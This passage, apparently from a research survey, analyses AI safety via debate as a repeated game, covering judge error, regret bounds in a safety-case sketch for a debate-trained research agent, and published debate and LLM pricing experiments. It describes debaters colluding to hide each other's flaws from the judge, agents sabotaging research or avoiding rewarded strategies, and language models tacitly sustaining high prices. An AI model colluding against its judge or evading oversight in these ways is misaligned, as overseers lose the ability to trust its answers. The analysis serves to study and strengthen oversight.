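In debate, the share of wrong answers may stay far above the share of wrong verdicts, whereas in online learning the share of wrong predictions eventually approaches the share of wrong labels. With 100 arguments in the example above (*d* = 25), wrong verdicts in 2% of rounds are enough to make a quarter of the answers wrong. This happens because most verdicts carry little information, and the judge errs on exactly the few that would have settled the question.

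### Whether random errors wash out

A real judge's errors may be less targeted. Buhl and colleagues argue that random errors should average out over training, so that only systematic ones matter. Another example from Lechner and colleagues helps test this claim.

Every question in this game has the same true answer, and each debater has two possible arguments. For each question, the judge rules against the truth on one of the four combinations of arguments, chosen at random, and for the truth on the other three. If the debaters argue at random, each verdict therefore has a three-quarters chance of being correct. If they also give the answer that most past verdicts favoured, they give fewer than nine wrong answers in total on average, however long they play.

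Now suppose that in a random third of rounds the judge rules for the false answer whatever the debaters say. The true answer then wins with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The verdicts are no more informative than coin tosses, so any strategy is wrong in half the rounds on average, which is 1.5 times the number of bad rounds.

If the judge tossed a coin in the bad rounds instead, the true answer would win with probability 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, and the majority of past verdicts would soon identify it. Buhl and colleagues are therefore right that errors cancel out when they favour neither side, but errors that always favour the false answer do not, even if they come at random times.

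Some human errors tend to favour one side. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 119 of the 188 judges who did not base their decision on inconsistencies in the debaters' stories sided with the debater who deliberately exploited a cognitive bias. Human judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues were also often wrong, even after a debate.

### How much the judge has to read

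A judge's time also limits how many rounds are practical. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. The judge can inspect bits of the question or the transcript, and can choose each bit after seeing the previous one.

Their main theorem covers PSPACE/poly, which extends PSPACE by giving the computer a hint of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the question. They prove that these are exactly the problems that debate can decide with a number of queries proportional to the logarithm of the question's length *n*:

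$$\mathsf{PSPACE/poly} \;=\; \{f : \mathrm{DQC}(f) \le O(\log n)\}$$

The method resembles doubly-efficient debate, but the debaters also do the judge's own calculation:

1. Alice and Bob debate as usual.
2. Alice writes out the calculation that the judge would use to reach a verdict, as a circuit of *s* simple logic gates with a value for each.
3. Bob points to one gate whose value he says is wrong.
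4. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log<sub>2</sub> *s* bits, then checks that gate's value against its two inputs, which takes three more.

Alice can't change the result without getting at least one gate wrong.

The judge also needs at least log<sub>2</sub> *n* queries if every bit of the question can affect the answer, because a judge who reads *q* bits has at most 2<sup>*q*</sup> positions to choose from. Letting the judge choose queries at random lowers this minimum by at most about three queries.

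Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a question of *n* = one million bits needs a minimum of about 20 queries, since log<sub>2</sub> of a million is 19.9. The number their method uses depends on the size of the judge's calculation. If that calculation needs *n*<sup>2</sup> gates, or a trillion, the judge makes 43 queries. That is still very few, but Alice has to write down a trillion values, so most of the work moves from the judge to the debater.

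At 43 queries per debate, training for the earlier budget of 470,000 rounds would take about 20 million queries. If each took a person ten seconds, one judge would need 28 years of full-time work. Developers would therefore probably still need an AI judge for most rounds, even though a single debate takes few queries to check.

Short checks also make each check more important, because the verdict depends on a single gate and an error there can decide the whole debate. If the judge were wrong in 1% of the 470,000 rounds, it would give 4,700 wrong verdicts. For the hardest lists of judges with *d* = 10, that many errors could cause more than 23,000 wrong answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave judge error out of their model and assume that debaters have unlimited computing power and know exactly how the judge works.

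### Regret after deployment

Wrong answers matter most once people rely on them. The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues concerns an AI research agent that a company trains by debate and runs in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the data centre. A second copy of the AI advises staff but cannot run code.

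The sketch makes four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction *ε*′ of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a slightly higher limit *ε* during deployment.
4. The agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome with an error rate of *ε*.

Regret supports the third claim. Questions change after deployment, and an AI may behave differently outside training. Developers therefore keep running debates on every answer and action, and retrain the models at regular intervals. If a new kind of question causes errors, the debates should expose them and the next update should correct them.

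The bound comes from Christiano (2021), in *Low-Stakes Alignment*. Let *c* be the most that any one decision can cost, and let *m* be the number of decisions the AI makes before retraining takes effect. Regret is now the difference between the total value an aligned AI would have produced and the value this one produced. With a perfect training objective, it is of order *cm*√*T* over *T* decisions. Buhl and colleagues add a term for the errors that remain at equilibrium:

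$$\text{Regret} \;=\; O\big(c\,m\sqrt{T}+c\,\varepsilon' T\big)$$

Suppose *c* is 1, *m* is 100, *ε*′ is 1% and the hidden constants are 1. The first term falls from 0.1 per decision over a million decisions to 0.01 over 100 million, because the AI adapts. The second term stays at 0.01 per decision however long the AI runs. Retraining can therefore correct for new questions, but not for a debate game that rewards some wrong answers. The results on judge error suggest that *ε*′ could be many times larger than the share of wrong verdicts.

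Christiano's argument for the first term applies to gradient descent on convex losses, which have no local minimum apart from the global one. Neural network losses are not convex. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold for them but offers only a heuristic argument.

The sketch depends on several further assumptions:

- **The debaters explore.** An AI could avoid trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. Developers need evidence that this isn't happening, which amounts to evidence that regret is low. Buhl and colleagues suggest, for instance, sampling many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much reward the AI should be able to find. They know of no robust method.
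- **Obfuscated arguments don't win.** The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate for this, and so on arguments that are stable under small errors.
- **Human judgement is good enough.** An AI that simulates human judges decides most debates, so developers must limit both the systematic errors of the humans and those of the simulation.
- **The stakes are low.** No small number of bad decisions can do serious harm before the next update.

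Developers would support the last assumption by estimating how many bad actions it takes to sabotage a piece of research. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, and each independently has a 1% chance of being bad. If sabotage takes 30 bad actions, the chance of at least that many in one run is less than one in a million. If it takes only 12, the chance is about 30%.

Assuming that errors are independent is generous, because an average error rate of 1% is also consistent with an agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and takes only bad actions in the hundredth. Buhl and colleagues reset the data centre so that errors can't build up from one run to the next, but this doesn't prevent errors from clustering within a run. A version of the model trained to find faults also debates the finished paper several times, and developers use the paper only if it passes every time. This extra check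 helps less if the judge makes the same mistake in each debate.

Buhl and colleagues don't think the argument is strong with current techniques, and they don't extend it to settings where a single bad decision could be catastrophic. There, the harm would come before retraining could correct the error.

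## Checking for collusion and exploitation across rounds

External and swap regret treat the opponent's moves as fixed, but in a repeated game the opponent can react. Two debaters might go easy on each other round after round, which would leave the judge worse off. Or one debater might give up early wins to influence what the other learns, then exploit that later.

### What patient debaters can sustain

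The main result about such reactions is the folk theorem. Suppose two players repeat a game with no known last round and care enough about the future. They can then sustain, as an equilibrium, any average payoffs that some mix of outcomes produces, provided that each player gets more than it could guarantee against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. Each player follows the arrangement as long as the other does, and threatens to punish any departure in later rounds. Hartline notes that this can sustain cooperation even where refusing to cooperate is a dominant strategy in each round taken alone.

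The theorem doesn't help the players in an ordinary zero-sum debate. If debater A can guarantee *v*, then debater B can guarantee 1 − *v*. Together these make up the whole reward, so no arrangement gives both debaters more. Suppose they agreed to ignore each other's flaws and each won half the time, when exposing a flaw would win 85% of the time. A debater who broke the agreement would gain 0.35 in that round. Its opponent couldn't punish it afterwards, because each debater can always guarantee 0.5 in a symmetric zero-sum game.

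Debate stops being zero-sum when the judge can reward both debaters, as in the format that Elasky and colleagues tested, or when both debaters have a stake in the judge's decision beyond winning. For example, two copies of one model might both prefer that the judge approve a piece of software, whichever copy wins the debate about it. In the conversation game that Hazan and colleagues considered, AIs can collaborate to convince a third AI or a human.

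Suppose each debater's case contains a flaw, and each debater can expose the other's flaw or stay silent about it. The table gives invented payoffs, with debater A's first.

| | B passes over A's flaw | B exposes A's flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes over B's flaw** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.8 |
| **A exposes B's flaw** | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4 |

These payoffs combine a zero-sum verdict with a small shared stake. The verdict gives each debater 0.5 if they make the same choice, and splits 0.85 to 0.15 if only one exposes a flaw. Each debater also gains 0.1 if the judge misses both flaws, and loses 0.05 if the judge learns of one or 0.1 if the judge learns of both.

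In a single round, exposing is a dominant strategy. It earns 0.8 instead of 0.6 against a silent opponent, and 0.4 instead of 0.1 against one that exposes. Now suppose the debaters repeat the game, and each gives the next round a weight of *δ* relative to the present one. Both follow the rule "stay silent until someone exposes a flaw, then expose in every round". Silence is worth keeping up if

$$\frac{0.6}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 0.8+\frac{0.4\,\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\quad \delta \ge 0.5$$

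A debater that breaks the silence gains 0.2 now and loses 0.2 in every later round, so it has no reason to do so if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. Mutual exposure in later rounds is a credible threat because it is an equilibrium of the single-round game.

A smaller shared stake requires more patience. If the stake is *s* instead of 0.1, and the other adjustments shrink in proportion, the condition becomes

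$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{0.35-1.5s}{0.35+0.5s}$$

For *s* = 0.01, debaters can sustain collusion only if they value the next round at least about 0.94 times as much as the current one. With no stake, the threshold is 1, which no debater that discounts the future can meet. A nearly zero-sum reward therefore makes collusion harder to sustain, but only an exactly zero-sum reward rules it out however patient the debaters are.

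Collusion also requires that the debaters not know which round is the last. If they know, both will expose each other in that round, so neither can deter exposure in the round before by threatening to punish it later. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the agreement fails from the start. Training that scores each debate separately gives a debater no reason to consider later rounds, but a model with aims of its own that extend beyond the current debate might still consider them.

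Mutual silence is one of many equilibria. Debater A could expose B's flaw in a third of rounds while B never exposes A's. B would still average 0.43, more than the 0.4 it can guarantee itself, so sufficiently patient debaters could sustain this outcome too. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, point out that this kind of theory shows which outcomes are possible but doesn't predict which one a given learning process will reach.

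### Why low-regret debaters expose each other

In the exposure game, a debater that passes over a flaw earns at least 0.2 less than it would by exposing it, whatever the opponent does in that round. A debater that passes over flaws in a share *z* of rounds therefore has an external regret of at least 0.2*z* per round. If its regret is 0.01 per round, it passes over flaws in at most 5% of rounds. Two such low-regret debaters end up exposing each other's flaws in almost every round and earning about 0.4 each, although 0.6 each was possible.

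One low-regret debater is enough to break the agreement. The bound on B's silence holds no matter how patient A is or what A threatens, because external regret doesn't account for threats.

The prediction depends on the size of the shared stake, *s*. Once *s* exceeds about 0.23, a debater facing a silent opponent gets a higher payoff from silence than from exposure. With a stake of 0.3, for example, mutual silence gives each debater 0.8, while exposing alone gives only 0.7. Mutual silence is then an equilibrium of the single round, and low-regret learners can settle on it without any threats.

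Developers can also use regret to look for collusion. In a record of mutual silence, each debater has an external regret of 0.2 per round, because exposing the flaw would have earned 0.8 against the same silent opponent. If the developers can measure only the verdicts and not the shared stake, the regret is larger, at 0.35. They could estimate it as described earlier, by trying, in saved debates, a reply that exposes the flaw. This works only if someone can find the flaw and is willing to supply the reply.

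Hartline describes a similar audit for sellers who set prices by algorithm. He defines competitive behaviour as vanishing swap regret, which an auditor can estimate from market records without seeing the algorithm's code. A seller can meet this standard whatever its rivals do. The number of rounds needed grows with the square of *k*/(*αr*), where *k* is the number of prices, *α* is the smallest probability with which the seller tries any price, and *r* is the regret the auditor will tolerate. With two choices, *α* and *r* both 0.05, a 5% chance of error and constants set to 1, the audit would take about 2.4 million rounds. It also works only if the seller tries each price sometimes. Debaters that never expose a flaw would leave no data on what happens when they do, so developers would have to insert the missing replies themselves.

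### Regret that counts the opponent's reaction

Low-regret debaters avoid collusion because they don't consider how their own play changes their opponent's. External regret ignores the same effect, so it is a strange measure of success against an opponent that reacts. It compares the player's result with what different moves would have earned if the opponent had still responded to the original ones (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012, *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*).

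Their alternative, policy regret, lets the opponent respond to the alternative moves. Let *i*<sub>*t*</sub> be the debater's text in round *t*, and let *J*<sub>*t*</sub> be the opponent's text as a function of everything the debater has played before. Then

$$\text{PolicyRegret} \;=\; \max_k \sum_{t=1}^{T} A\big(k,\,J_t(k,\ldots,k)\big) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} A\big(i_t,\,J_t(i_1,\ldots,i_{t-1})\big)$$

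Suppose debater B does not expose A's flaw in the first round of the exposure game, and in each later round copies what A did in the previous one. The table compares two ways for A to play 100 rounds.

| | A always exposes | A always passes over |
|---|---|---|
| A's total payoff | 40.4 | 60 |
| A's external regret | 0 | 20 |
| A's policy regret | 19.6 | 0 |

A can keep external regret low only by exposing almost every time, which gives it policy regret of nearly 0.2 per round. Keeping policy regret low requires A to stay silent almost every time. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that, against some opponents, any play with low regret of one kind has high regret of the other.

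Minimising policy regret is the more sensible goal for getting a debater a high payoff, but in this example it is worse for the judge, because the debater would learn to keep quiet whenever the opponent rewarded silence.

Low policy regret is also impossible to guarantee in general. In the proof by Arora, Dekel and Tewari, the opponent punishes the player for the rest of the game if the player's first move was a particular one, so a player that starts with that move can never recover. If the opponent remembers only the last *m* rounds, the player can do better by repeating each choice for a block of rounds before judging it. The opponent's memory of earlier choices then affects only the first *m* rounds of each block. For a game of a million rounds, the best block length is about 100. Repeating choices slows learning, because regret of order √*T* becomes policy regret of order *T*<sup>2/3</sup>.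 With constants set to 1, reaching an average regret of 0.05 per round takes 8,000 rounds instead of 400.

The conflict disappears when both players use ordinary low-regret methods such as exponential weights. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues call these methods stable, because changing the opponent's last few moves hardly changes what the learner does next. An opponent that barely reacts is close to one whose moves are fixed, so both kinds of regret are low at the same time. Their result covers reactions to a fixed number of recent rounds, but an opponent can still greatly change a stable learner's behaviour over many rounds.

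They also describe policy equilibria, the outcomes that players with low policy regret can reach together. Every coarse correlated equilibrium corresponds to a policy equilibrium, but some policy equilibria, such as mutual silence in the exposure game, are not coarse correlated equilibria. If both debaters start out silent and copy each other's previous move, they earn 0.6 each. A debater that switched to exposing in every round would soon face an opponent doing the same and earn 0.4.

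### Exploiting a low-regret debater

A player can benefit from planning over many rounds against a low-regret learner. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a strategic player who knows that the opponent is learning. Its benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most that the strategic player can get per round by committing to one mixed strategy and letting the opponent reply as well as possible. Under mild conditions, the strategic player can get at least about this much against any low-regret learner by playing that strategy in every round.

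The strategic debater can get more against some learners. Deng and colleagues consider mean-based learners, such as exponential weights and Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, which nearly always play the argument with the highest total payoff so far. The table shows their example, in which the learner has three arguments, with one small payoff set to 0.1. The strategic debater's payoff is listed first.

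| | Learner: left | Learner: middle | Learner: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategic debater: top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Strategic debater: bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The strategic debater would like to play bottom while the learner plays right. But a learner that expected bottom would play middle, and the strategic debater cannot earn more than 0 by committing to a strategy.

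Over 1,000 rounds, it can do much better by playing top for the first 500 and bottom for the rest. These are the totals that each of the learner's arguments would have earned:

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | What the learner plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | (end) |

From round 551 on, middle is the learner's best reply, but the learner plays right because middle did poorly in the first half. The strategic debater therefore earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, or an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game.

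The learner's external regret is zero, because it earned nothing in total and no fixed argument would have earned more. Its swap regret is 450, because it would have earned that much more by playing middle in the 450 rounds where it played right. A learner with low swap regret avoids the trap. Hartline explains that it keeps a separate record for each argument, covering only the rounds in which it plays that argument. When it switches to right, it starts a new record, and middle looks better almost at once.

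Deng and colleagues proved that the strategic player cannot beat the Stackelberg value by a lasting amount per round if the learner has low swap regret, the learner has only two choices, or the players' payoffs always add up to the same number. Payoffs in ordinary zero-sum debate always add up to zero, so low external regret is enough there. Anything the strategic debater wins above the value of the game is a loss to the learner, and the learner's regret limits that loss.

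A player can still gain temporarily by exploiting how its opponent learns. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives the example of a goalkeeper who gradually learns where a penalty taker shoots. The kicker can profit from the goalkeeper's adjustments by alternating between strategies near the equilibrium. Earlier work had found gains of order √*T* over *T* rounds against learners that see exact payoffs. The paper shows that random errors in the learner's payoff totals do not generally remove these gains. Over a million rounds, a gain of this order is about 1,000 wins, or 0.001 per round, with constants set to 1. Noise in a debater's scores therefore can't be relied on to prevent exploitation, but a zero-sum reward keeps the damage small.

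Swap regret matters much more in general-sum debates. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that low swap regret is necessary as well as sufficient to prevent a strategic player from gaining much more than its Stackelberg value. If a learner's swap regret is *R* on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which a strategic player gains *R*/2 more than the Stackelberg value in total. In this game, the strategic player's payoff in each round is half of what the learner would have gained by making its best swaps. A learner that replies optimally to a committed strategy has nothing to gain from swapping, so the Stackelberg value is at most zero. Over the actual run, the strategic player's payoffs add up to *R*/2.

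Even low swap regret may not prevent exploitation. In an example from Hartline, the learner loses only 0.01 each time it makes the choice that the strategic player wants, and the strategic player earns 1. A learner with a swap regret of 0.005 per round can make that choice in half of all rounds, so the strategic player earns 0.5 per round, although the Stackelberg value is 0. Debates with nearly equal arguments could have the same problem.

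Private information and turn-taking in real debates call for stronger protection than low swap regret. If the learner knows something about each question that the strategic player does not, running a separate low-swap-regret method for every kind of question is not always enough. Mansour and colleagues define a stricter measure, polytope swap regret, and keeping it low is enough. Rubinstein and Zhao (2024), in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, showed that a large class of learners needs to keep it low, provided that no kind of question is negligibly rare. Hartline notes that extensive-form games, which include debates with several turns, also require more than low swap regret.

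### Language models in repeated pricing games

Pricing experiments show that language models can reach cooperative outcomes without being told to collude. The experiments did not involve debate, and sellers share an interest in high prices, so the results apply more to debates where the debaters also share an interest than to strictly zero-sum ones.

Bichler and colleagues studied two sellers of the same product, where the cheaper seller gets every customer and a tie splits them. In a single round, competition drives the price down to about cost. They first tested seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 pairings, including each algorithm against itself, for ten million periods. Of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price. Two copies of UCB kept the price at 0.93 on a scale where 0 is cost and 1 is the highest price allowed. UCB guarantees low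 regret only when payoffs are random draws from fixed distributions, and here the payoffs shift as the rival learns and changes its prices.

The type of regret matters here too. In every correlated equilibrium of this market, each seller's profit is at most the margin from a single price step. Coarse correlated equilibria can have much higher prices, so low external regret alone doesn't guarantee competitive prices.

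The researchers then let language models set prices in two set-ups. In one, the model chose a price every period after reading the full history, including its rival's prices. In the other, it read a summary of its own results every 25 or 50 periods and gave a probability for each price on a list. Two models with the full history kept prices well above cost, while two with summaries moved towards the competitive price.

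The models' written plans may explain this. When models had the full history, 94% of their plans mentioned themes such as avoiding a price war or setting a high price for the rival to follow, compared with 34% when they read summaries every 25 periods. Models with the full history sometimes rejected a profitable price cut because they expected the rival to respond with lower prices later. The same reasoning sustains silence in the exposure game, and external regret does not account for it. Bichler and colleagues caution that such explanations may not reflect how a model reaches its decision.

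To separate the causes of high prices, researchers changed one feature at a time in a market with two slightly different products, running each version five times. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices high. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full history with a summary lowered prices the most, though results varied widely between runs. If debaters behave similarly, what they can see of earlier rounds may matter more than the form of their answers.

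Language models also exploited slower learners. Over 2,000 periods, the model that read summaries every 25 periods earned 71% to 72% of total profits against each of four standard algorithms, with ten runs per pairing. It mainly undercut rivals that were still exploring, rather than running a long campaign like the one in Deng and colleagues' example. The advantage depended on how much the rival could learn from each period. In a 300-period game, an algorithm that used its rival's prices to work out what every alternative price would have earned made 71% of total profits against a language model with the full history.

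Cooperation can extend beyond setting prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which firms run by language models chose how much of several goods to produce. The firms had persistent memory and divided the markets between them, each specialising in different goods, even though they could not communicate.

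## Testing the model with language models and people

Experiments on debate can test three parts of the repeated-game model: whether debaters have low regret, whether noise helps them, and whether play settles where the judge's verdicts are right. Evidence for one part is weak evidence for the others. For example, a judge may choose the right answer after one debate between untrained debaters, but that doesn't show where play would settle after thousands of rounds.

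### The first experiment

Chen and colleagues ran their own test in December 2023 and January 2024. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now far behind the best, played both debaters and the judge. The researchers drew 100 questions from the easy subset of QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, because GPT-3.5 did poorly on the hard subset. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Both could read the passage and quote from it, while the judge saw only their arguments. Each debate ran for up to five pairs of turns, and after each pair the judge gave feedback and a probability for each answer.

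There were four conditions:

- In the control, the debaters always chose the most likely next token.
- With reward noise, each debater saw the judge's probabilities with a separate random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the judge reported 0.5, a debater saw a number below 0.3 or above 0.7 about a third of the time.
- With debater sampling, the debaters drew their words at random at a temperature of 0.8.
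- The combined condition used both kinds of noise.

All three noisy conditions produced more correct verdicts than the control, but the increase was statistically significant only in the combined condition (*p* = 0.045, one-tailed). In that condition, the judge also failed to choose an answer in fewer debates (*p* = 0.035). The paper shows the accuracy percentages only in a chart. With 100 debates per condition, *p* = 0.045 implies a difference in accuracy of about 12 percentage points if roughly half the verdicts were correct.

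This is weak evidence that noise helps. Chen and colleagues compared three treatments with one control. Three independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false positive 14% of the time, and the usual correction would require a *p*-value below 0.017. A two-tailed test, which allows for the possibility that noise does harm, would double the *p*-value from 0.045 to 0.09. With only 100 debates per condition, the difference would also have to be about 18 points or more for even a one-tailed test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

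The noise also differed from a smooth oracle's noise, which applies to totals over all past rounds. In the experiment, a debater read a noisy score for the current debate or chose its next words more freely. Nothing carried over between debates, so the debaters could not learn across rounds, and Chen and colleagues did not measure regret.

The published transcripts suggest a simpler reason why noise might help. In one control debate, both debaters repeated almost identical turns in the last three exchanges and quoted the same sentence about expense-account lunches to support opposite answers. Random sampling may just have broken up this kind of repetition.

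A second transcript covers the same question with reward noise, but with the debaters' answers swapped. The judge chose debater A both times and so endorsed opposite answers. One question is not enough to establish a bias towards debater A, but because of the swap, the two debates differed in more than the noise.

### Measured regret

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) measures the regret of language models in online learning tasks and repeated games with several players, all much smaller than debate. It reports that the regret of pre-trained models can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, which is the sign of failed learning described earlier.

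For example, suppose a test finds that a model's total regret is 10 after 100 rounds. If regret grows with √*T*, it will be about 20 after 400 rounds, and regret per round will have halved. If regret grows linearly, it will be 40, and regret per round will be unchanged. A good result over 400 rounds is not a guarantee, because a harder opponent might cause linear regret.

Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, summarise later evidence that models without special training explored too little unless outside software helped them, used what they had learnt inconsistently, and did worse when conditions changed. The last problem matters for debate because each debater's opponent is also learning.

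Developers could instead train a model to have low regret. The 2024 paper proposed a training objective called regret loss. The model plays many randomly generated sequences of rounds, and training adjusts its parameters *φ* to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[h(\text{Regret}_\phi)\big]$$

where *h* is a convex function such as the square. Nobody has to show the model a low-regret algorithm to copy.

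Park and Ozdaglar study what this objective does to a single attention layer, the basic component of a language model. In each round, the layer reads the losses of every option in all earlier rounds, *ℓ*<sub>1</sub>, …, *ℓ*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, and outputs a mixed strategy. One setting of its parameters produces

$$\pi_t \;=\; \text{softmax}\Big(-k\sum_{s<t}\ell_s\Big)$$

This is the exponential-weights method described earlier, with losses in place of payoffs and a learning rate of *k*. Park and Ozdaglar prove that for some *k* of order 1/√*T*, ignoring logarithmic factors, this setting is a stationary point of regret loss, so small changes to the parameters have no first-order effect on that loss.

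They also introduce a swap-regret loss and prove a similar result for a layer with several attention heads, which together carry out Blum and Mansour's method.

These theorems do not show that training will find the low-regret setting, because a stationary point need not be a minimum. They also assume that the layer receives the loss of every option, but no debater could read a list of 2<sup>1700</sup> losses. An earlier follow-up to the 2024 paper found that training on regret-based signals helped models adapt in single-agent tasks. This is encouraging for low-regret training, but those tasks did not involve an opponent.

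A model's regret may also depend on how the prompt describes past rounds. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) examines this in repeated routing games, comparing agents that see only their own past actions with agents that also see other players' actions, and payoff feedback with regret feedback. In the pricing experiments described earlier, a similar change to the history shown to models changed prices substantially, so a regret measurement should specify the prompt as well as the model.

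*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) presents a more optimistic theory. If reasoning models learn to predict their opponents from past play and respond well to those predictions, their play should eventually match a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. In the experiments, Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, played against copies of itself in five repeated games under three decision rules.

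This kind of equilibrium would not be enough to make debate safe, because patient debaters in the exposure game can also reach one by staying silent. A test of debaters therefore has to measure regret as well as convergence.

### Whether judges reach the right answer

Most experiments with debaters have measured only whether the judge's verdicts are right. The early ones used QuALITY with the passage hidden from the judge, and debates of one or two turns did not significantly help the judge. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that longer debates between people led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. GPT-4 debaters did not produce the same benefit.

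*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that debates between stronger AI debaters beat consultancy, and that human judges were more accurate than AI ones. However, in 2024 Kenton and others tested judges who could see as much as the debaters, and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of the gains in earlier experiments came from debaters retrieving evidence that the judge lacked.

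Those debaters did not learn from the verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes an early attempt to train debaters, which first required training the judge. As the judge, GPT-4-Turbo gave overconfident probabilities and agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time; a well-calibrated judge would have done so about half the time. Since the judge's probabilities serve as the debaters' payoffs, the researchers fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts from earlier experiments.

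Carro and colleagues tested whether debate could correct judges who began with false beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing claims, ten for each of ten little-known developments in science and technology. Their experiments involved 507 people, and in each condition about half began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed is likely to accept a false claim about how the United States regulated them. The debaters argued for the opposing claims in three turns each, using up to 100 words per turn.

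Of the 92 human judges who saw a debate, 38 (41%) were correct before it and 53 (58%) after it, so debate corrected more judges than it misled. With consultancy, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. But 58% is not clearly better than guessing, because the margin of error is about ten points either way. The final gap of about nine points between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance.

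Judges were more often correct when they were more confident. In a larger sample that included judges from the group experiments, 61.3% of all verdicts after the debate were correct, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, little better than individual judges, while votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time. Letting people discuss the debate before their final answer did not measurably improve accuracy.

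AI judges started from much higher accuracy when Carro and colleagues gave them no beliefs to adopt:

| AI judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The comparison with people is not quite fair, because a judge who starts at 93% can gain at most seven percentage points. But that limit cannot explain why some judges got worse.

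Carro and colleagues also used prompts to give AI judges true or false beliefs. After the debate, the accuracy of judges with false beliefs fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 but rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge that keeps its false belief may be following its instructions, so these results may understate how well debate corrects errors that a model makes on its own.

Discussion among AI judges could spread errors. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were right but in the minority after the debate gave up the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while minority judges who were wrong adopted it only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. A panel's diversity therefore seems to matter more than its size, as the earlier calculation of effective votes would suggest.

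These experiments test the judge's side of the model. The debaters were not trained to win in front of this judge, so their arguments may be very different from those they would use at equilibrium.

### Why competitive debate can fail

The payoff matrix favours honesty only if the judge reacts differently to true and false arguments. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, analyse what happens when it does not. Their judge starts with some evidence about a yes-or-no question and updates on a message from each debater:

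$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid m_A,m_B)}{P(\text{no}\mid m_A,m_B)} \;=\; \Lambda_0+\log\frac{P(m_A\mid \text{yes})}{P(m_A\mid \text{no})}+\log\frac{P(m_B\mid \text{yes})}{P(m_B\mid \text{no})}$$

Here Λ<sub>0</sub> is the log-odds before the debate, and every probability is also conditioned on the initial evidence. Suppose the question is whether a solution contains an error, and a critic presents a counterexample for 60% of faulty solutions but only 10% of correct ones. Hearing a counterexample multiplies the odds of an error by six. If the critic invents counterexamples equally often for both kinds of solution, the ratio is one and hearing a counterexample doesn't change the judge's odds.

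The second case can be an equilibrium, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium. The debaters care only about the verdict, which depends only on the initial evidence and what they say, so neither has a reason to make its messages depend on the truth. Chen, Niu and colleagues prove that, in the worst equilibrium of competitive debate, an ideal judge does no better than it would without the debate.

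The proof treats debate as cheap talk, meaning that messages don't directly affect payoffs and the judge cannot test them. That assumption fails in the earlier example of the empty password, where the judge can try the password and catch a debater who lied about it. A debater then gets a higher payoff for a true statement than for a false one, so babbling need not be an equilibrium. Chen, Niu and colleagues accept that competitive debate can also have informative equilibria, and that other experiments seem to have reached them.

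They then rank three forms of debate, with collaboration at least as good as seeking consensus, which is at least as good as competition. But their definitions are uneven because they use the worst equilibrium for competition and the best for the other two. They also assume that collaborating debaters want to inform the judge, which leaves the problem of finding a suitable reward, as in Lechner and colleagues' cooperative model.

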